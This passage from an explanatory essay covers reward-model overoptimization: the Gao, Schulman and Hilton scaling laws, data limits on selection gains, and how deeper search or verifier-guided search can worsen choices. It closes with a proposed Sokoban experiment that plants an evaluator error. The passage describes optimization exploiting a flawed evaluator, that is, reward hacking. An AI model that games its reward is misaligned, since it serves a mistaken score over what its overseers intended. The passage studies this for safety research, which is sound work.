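| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.001 |

The evaluator's average error is only 0.01, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. It also improves the robot's choices at first, but with a thousand candidates, the robot almost always drives into the door.

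In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they selected answers with a small reward model and scored the chosen answers with the large one. As selection became stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

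When the small model picks the best of n answers, the true score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score is 0.83 when the program picks from 10 answers, 1.00 from 100, 0.95 from 1,000 and 0.66 from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

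The best-of-N formula can't produce such a fall, because candidates with higher scores are always better on average when errors are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues conclude that real reward models must make more harmful kinds of error. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at about the same d.

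Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of data behind the evaluator. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard and trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

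where σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on how far selection may move the policy (the same quantity as d²), and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and to 4.5σ with a million. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about a third. Aouad and colleagues found that a law of this form closely fitted their experiments. An evaluator that learned from little experience could therefore restrict a later search however many candidates it compared, unless training kept improving the evaluator.

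Overoptimization doesn't require a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. An entangled network could have the same problem even if researchers couldn't identify any part of it as the evaluator.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

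Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that looking further ahead leads to worse decisions in some artificial games. Part of the reason is that taking the best of several scores makes an overestimate more likely, as it did in tree search over programs. If an evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at random and a player's only two moves both lose, scoring the current position wrongly predicts a win 10% of the time. Scoring the positions after each move and taking the better score does so 19% of the time.

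Chess programs usually benefit from deeper search. Later work suggested that this is because neighbouring positions have related values and search can reach positions where the result is certain. A search inside a trained network may lack both advantages if its world model is inaccurate or its plans never reach a clear result.

Language models show similar limits when a verifier, a model trained to judge solutions, guides the search. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used a verifier to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that searching step by step with a verifier helped on moderately difficult problems, but more search could reduce accuracy on easy ones. In 2025, Fei Yu and colleagues reported that such searches outperformed repeated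 sampling with few candidates but fell behind it with many, because the verifier discarded correct partial solutions.

Errors in an inherited evaluator might therefore do little harm while a network can compare only a few plans. They could matter much more if the network later got more computation, or if engineers placed it inside a larger search program.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

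Researchers could test inheritance directly by planting a known error in an evaluator before search forms, then tracking the error through training. The Sokoban network is a practical choice because its selection weights are already known. Researchers could first train only the critic, on games played at random, with a false bonus for pushing boxes over blue squares. They would then remove the bonus and train the whole network to play, using levels with blue squares for some copies and levels without them for others. A control group would start with a critic never trained with the bonus.

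The researchers would use probes to track the critic's internal representation of value before, during and after the selection weights form. They would then edit this representation in the finished network and check whether the agent's whole plan changed. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Plans when blue squares appear in a test | Effect of editing the old evaluator |
|---|---|---|
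| The search inherits the evaluator unchanged | Favour blue squares in both groups | Redirects plans |
| Training corrects the evaluator | Favour blue squares only if training had none | Redirects plans |
| The search has its own scores | Ignore blue squares | Changes the critic's output but not the plans |
| The goal is an input | Follow the goal supplied | Little effect if the goal stays the same |
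| Several evaluators compete | Favour blue squares only in some contexts | Redirects plans only in those contexts |

To test the account in which the goal is an input, the researchers would need a version of the game with more than one type of goal. They would also have to save the network often during early training, because the selection weights changed within a few million steps. If those weights formed before the network had connected the critic to its planning, a negative result would show only that the connection formed too late for the critic to influence them.
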